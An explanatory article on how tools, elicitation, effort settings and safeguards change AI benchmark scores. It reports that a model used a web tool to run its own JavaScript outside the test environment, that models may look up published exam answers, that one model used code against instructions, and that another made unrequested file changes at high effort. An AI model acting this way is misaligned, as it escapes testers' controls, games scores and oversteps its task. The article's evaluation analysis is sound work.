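Comparing one model's score with tools to another's without them can reverse their ranking. DeepSeek's larger model with tools scored higher than Mythos Preview without them, but Mythos Preview led when both models had tools and when neither did. Its lead was 14.1 points without tools and 4.7 with them. The no-tools scores are better for comparing the models' knowledge and reasoning, but the scores with tools matter more when choosing a research assistant.

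Mixing conditions can also exaggerate progress. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes Scale AI's official leaderboard for excluding tools, which it says causes confusion about the best score. A graph that starts at 8% without tools and ends at 74.2% with them combines the effects of better models and tools. Most of the rise still comes from better models, since Mythos Preview had already reached 56.8% without tools.

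Two scores may not be comparable even when both models used tools. LLM Reference lists 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 62.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Spark had a web browser and a command line, and OpenAI's o3-mini graded its answers. DeepSeek didn't specify its tools. Anthropic let Mythos Preview use up to three million tokens per question, periodically condensing earlier text to make room. For Claude Fable 5.1, the limit was one million tokens with no condensing, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A difference of four or five points between companies may therefore come partly from how they ran the test.

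### What search and code each contribute

Anthropic gave its models search and code at the same time, so the HLE scores with tools don't show the effect of each one separately. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same model with neither, with search alone, with code alone and with both. Other benchmarks give a better idea of how code affects scores.

Running code now adds little to the best models' scores on school competition mathematics, because they rarely need it. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, without tools and 100% when it could run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools.

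Tools made even less difference to Claude Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, which takes its problems from recent research papers. The model scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. It attempted 49 problems four times each, so the gain was five more correct answers out of 196.

Code can help far more when the task requires trying many possibilities. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 2, 4, 6 and 6, one solution is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. There are at most 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and a short program can check them all almost instantly.

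Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, wanted to know whether models could find solutions by reasoning, so they told three models not to use code. Gemini and DeepSeek's model followed the instruction, but the researchers had to disable code in ChatGPT. (Online studies of people have the same problem, except that the researchers can't disable anything.)

Tools also help models read images. Chartography is a set of 100 tasks with unusual charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In the test with tools, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 crop the image and run code, so it could enlarge part of a chart and perhaps measure it. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's report. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the scores in the last two.

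| Model | Chartography, no tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 89 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 92 | 19 |

From the first row to the last, the no-tools score more than doubles, while the score with tools rises by only nine points. The scores with tools therefore hide most of the improvement in how well the models read charts by themselves. Exam scores similarly hide students' own improvement when the students use a good AI assistant.

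Tools remain useful even though the gains from them are shrinking. Fable 5.2 got 8% of the tasks wrong with tools and 27% without them, a large reduction in errors for somebody who needs to read charts at work.

How much search helps on HLE is harder to estimate. The question writers were supposed to avoid questions that a quick internet search could answer, but a model with a million tokens can look up an obscure definition, follow references and check its reasoning against a textbook. DeepSeek's gains of 14 and 17 points are much larger than the gains from tools on competition or research mathematics, so search may account for a good part of them. This is only a guess, because the models and questions differ.

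### Finding published answers

A model with web search may find the exam answers instead of working them out. HLE is especially vulnerable to this because its makers published most of the questions for other researchers to use. Finding a web page that repeats an exam question with its answer is more like using a stolen answer key than like looking up a theorem in an old paper, which is a legitimate part of research.

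For Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such a source. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. Meta also blocked several sites for Muse Spark, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, where people share datasets.

Marking those answers wrong can overcorrect. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions without copying, but finds the published answers to five typical ones, three of which it would have solved by itself. It scores 62 if the tester accepts all five answers and 57 if the tester marks them wrong. Rerunning the five questions with the offending page blocked would give a result closer to 60. Marking the answers wrong is still safer than accepting them, because it can't reward copying.

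A tool can do more than the tester intended. Anthropic found in internal testing that a model with an unrestricted tool for opening web pages could use public websites to run its own JavaScript outside the test environment, which let it make any web request. Anthropic replaced the tool with one that can open only addresses already in the conversation, such as search results. A school makes a similar check when it looks for calculators that can communicate with other machines.

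Taking away search doesn't prevent every leak, because a model may have learned the answers in training. Anthropic admits this possibility for ArXivMath, whose problems came from papers posted in June 2026 that may have been in the model's training data. Scale AI kept a private set of HLE questions for this reason. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the public answers.

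### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

New questions are the best protection against leaks, and the International Mathematical Olympiad provides six every year. Contestants write proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They can use paper and drawing instruments but not calculators.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit. This was worth 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of the problems.

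This comparison is unusually fair for an AI benchmark, because reasoning in writing without tools is reasonably similar to what a contestant does with paper. Letting the model run code would have made it less fair, even though the problems ask for proofs, because testing small cases with a program can reveal the pattern to prove. Some differences remained. For example, DeepMind said its model explored several lines of reasoning at once, which a single contestant can't do.

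The no-tools rule also makes the result easier to interpret, because readers don't have to work out how much of it was due to a search engine or a proof-checking program. Contests like this are now becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 United States Olympiad.

### When leaving out tools is the mistake

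An examiner who tests a person's memory worries that a hidden aid will make the score too high, while someone who tests whether an AI model could help build a weapon worries that the score will be too low because the test leaves out tools that real users will have. The developer may then release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

Testers therefore put effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. They may improve the instructions, allow longer reasoning, provide tools or let the model try repeatedly. They also improve the harness, the software that runs the model's tools, gives it information and tracks its work.

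GDP.pdf is a set of 100 realistic tasks based on PDF documents. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5 completed 29.8% of them under the standard conditions, 72.7% with Anthropic's internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Scores could rise as much on a test of dangerous abilities. If the danger threshold on such a test were 50%, a model with these scores would be judged safe under the standard conditions but dangerous with either the harness or Python tools.

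ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that official scores count only the language model's own performance. ARC Prize argues that a future system with general intelligence shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness and 97.7% with Anthropic's own. The lower score is more relevant to ARC Prize's question, and the higher one is more relevant to anyone judging what the model could do once released.

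Repeated attempts can matter as much as tools. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time looks harmless in a single trial, but has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20. Repeated attempts help a criminal only if he can tell which one worked. He can usually tell when a program has broken into a computer, but it may be much harder to tell whether laboratory instructions are correct.

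A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to a program are good enough for a real project to accept. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down. Anthropic had seen a similar decline with Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the test. A model fails if it changes files outside the task, and Fable 5.1 made more small, unrequested changes at higher effort. Telling it to be brief helped, although the scores Anthropic reported came from runs without this instruction.

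To find a model's best performance, a tester therefore has to try several settings instead of assuming the most expensive one is best. Differences in effort can also make comparisons between companies' models misleading. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode at its second-highest setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Some of that gap may come from the difference in settings.

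Safety features can also hide ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted. The 53% figure better reflects the model's usefulness to a customer who wants answers, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and somebody might find a way to get around the refusal.

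Anthropic deals with this by choosing which version of a model to test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to learn what the public will experience. For some safety tests, it also uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. On one test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling.

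People can also fail to get the best out of a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On that task, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model.

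Those estimates are opinions, because nobody did the same work unaided. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the trial may have underestimated how much the model could help. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model's poor judgement, which Anthropic also describes, probably contributed to the low scores, and the software may have too. Anthropic would need to repeat the trial with better tools to find out how much difference they made.
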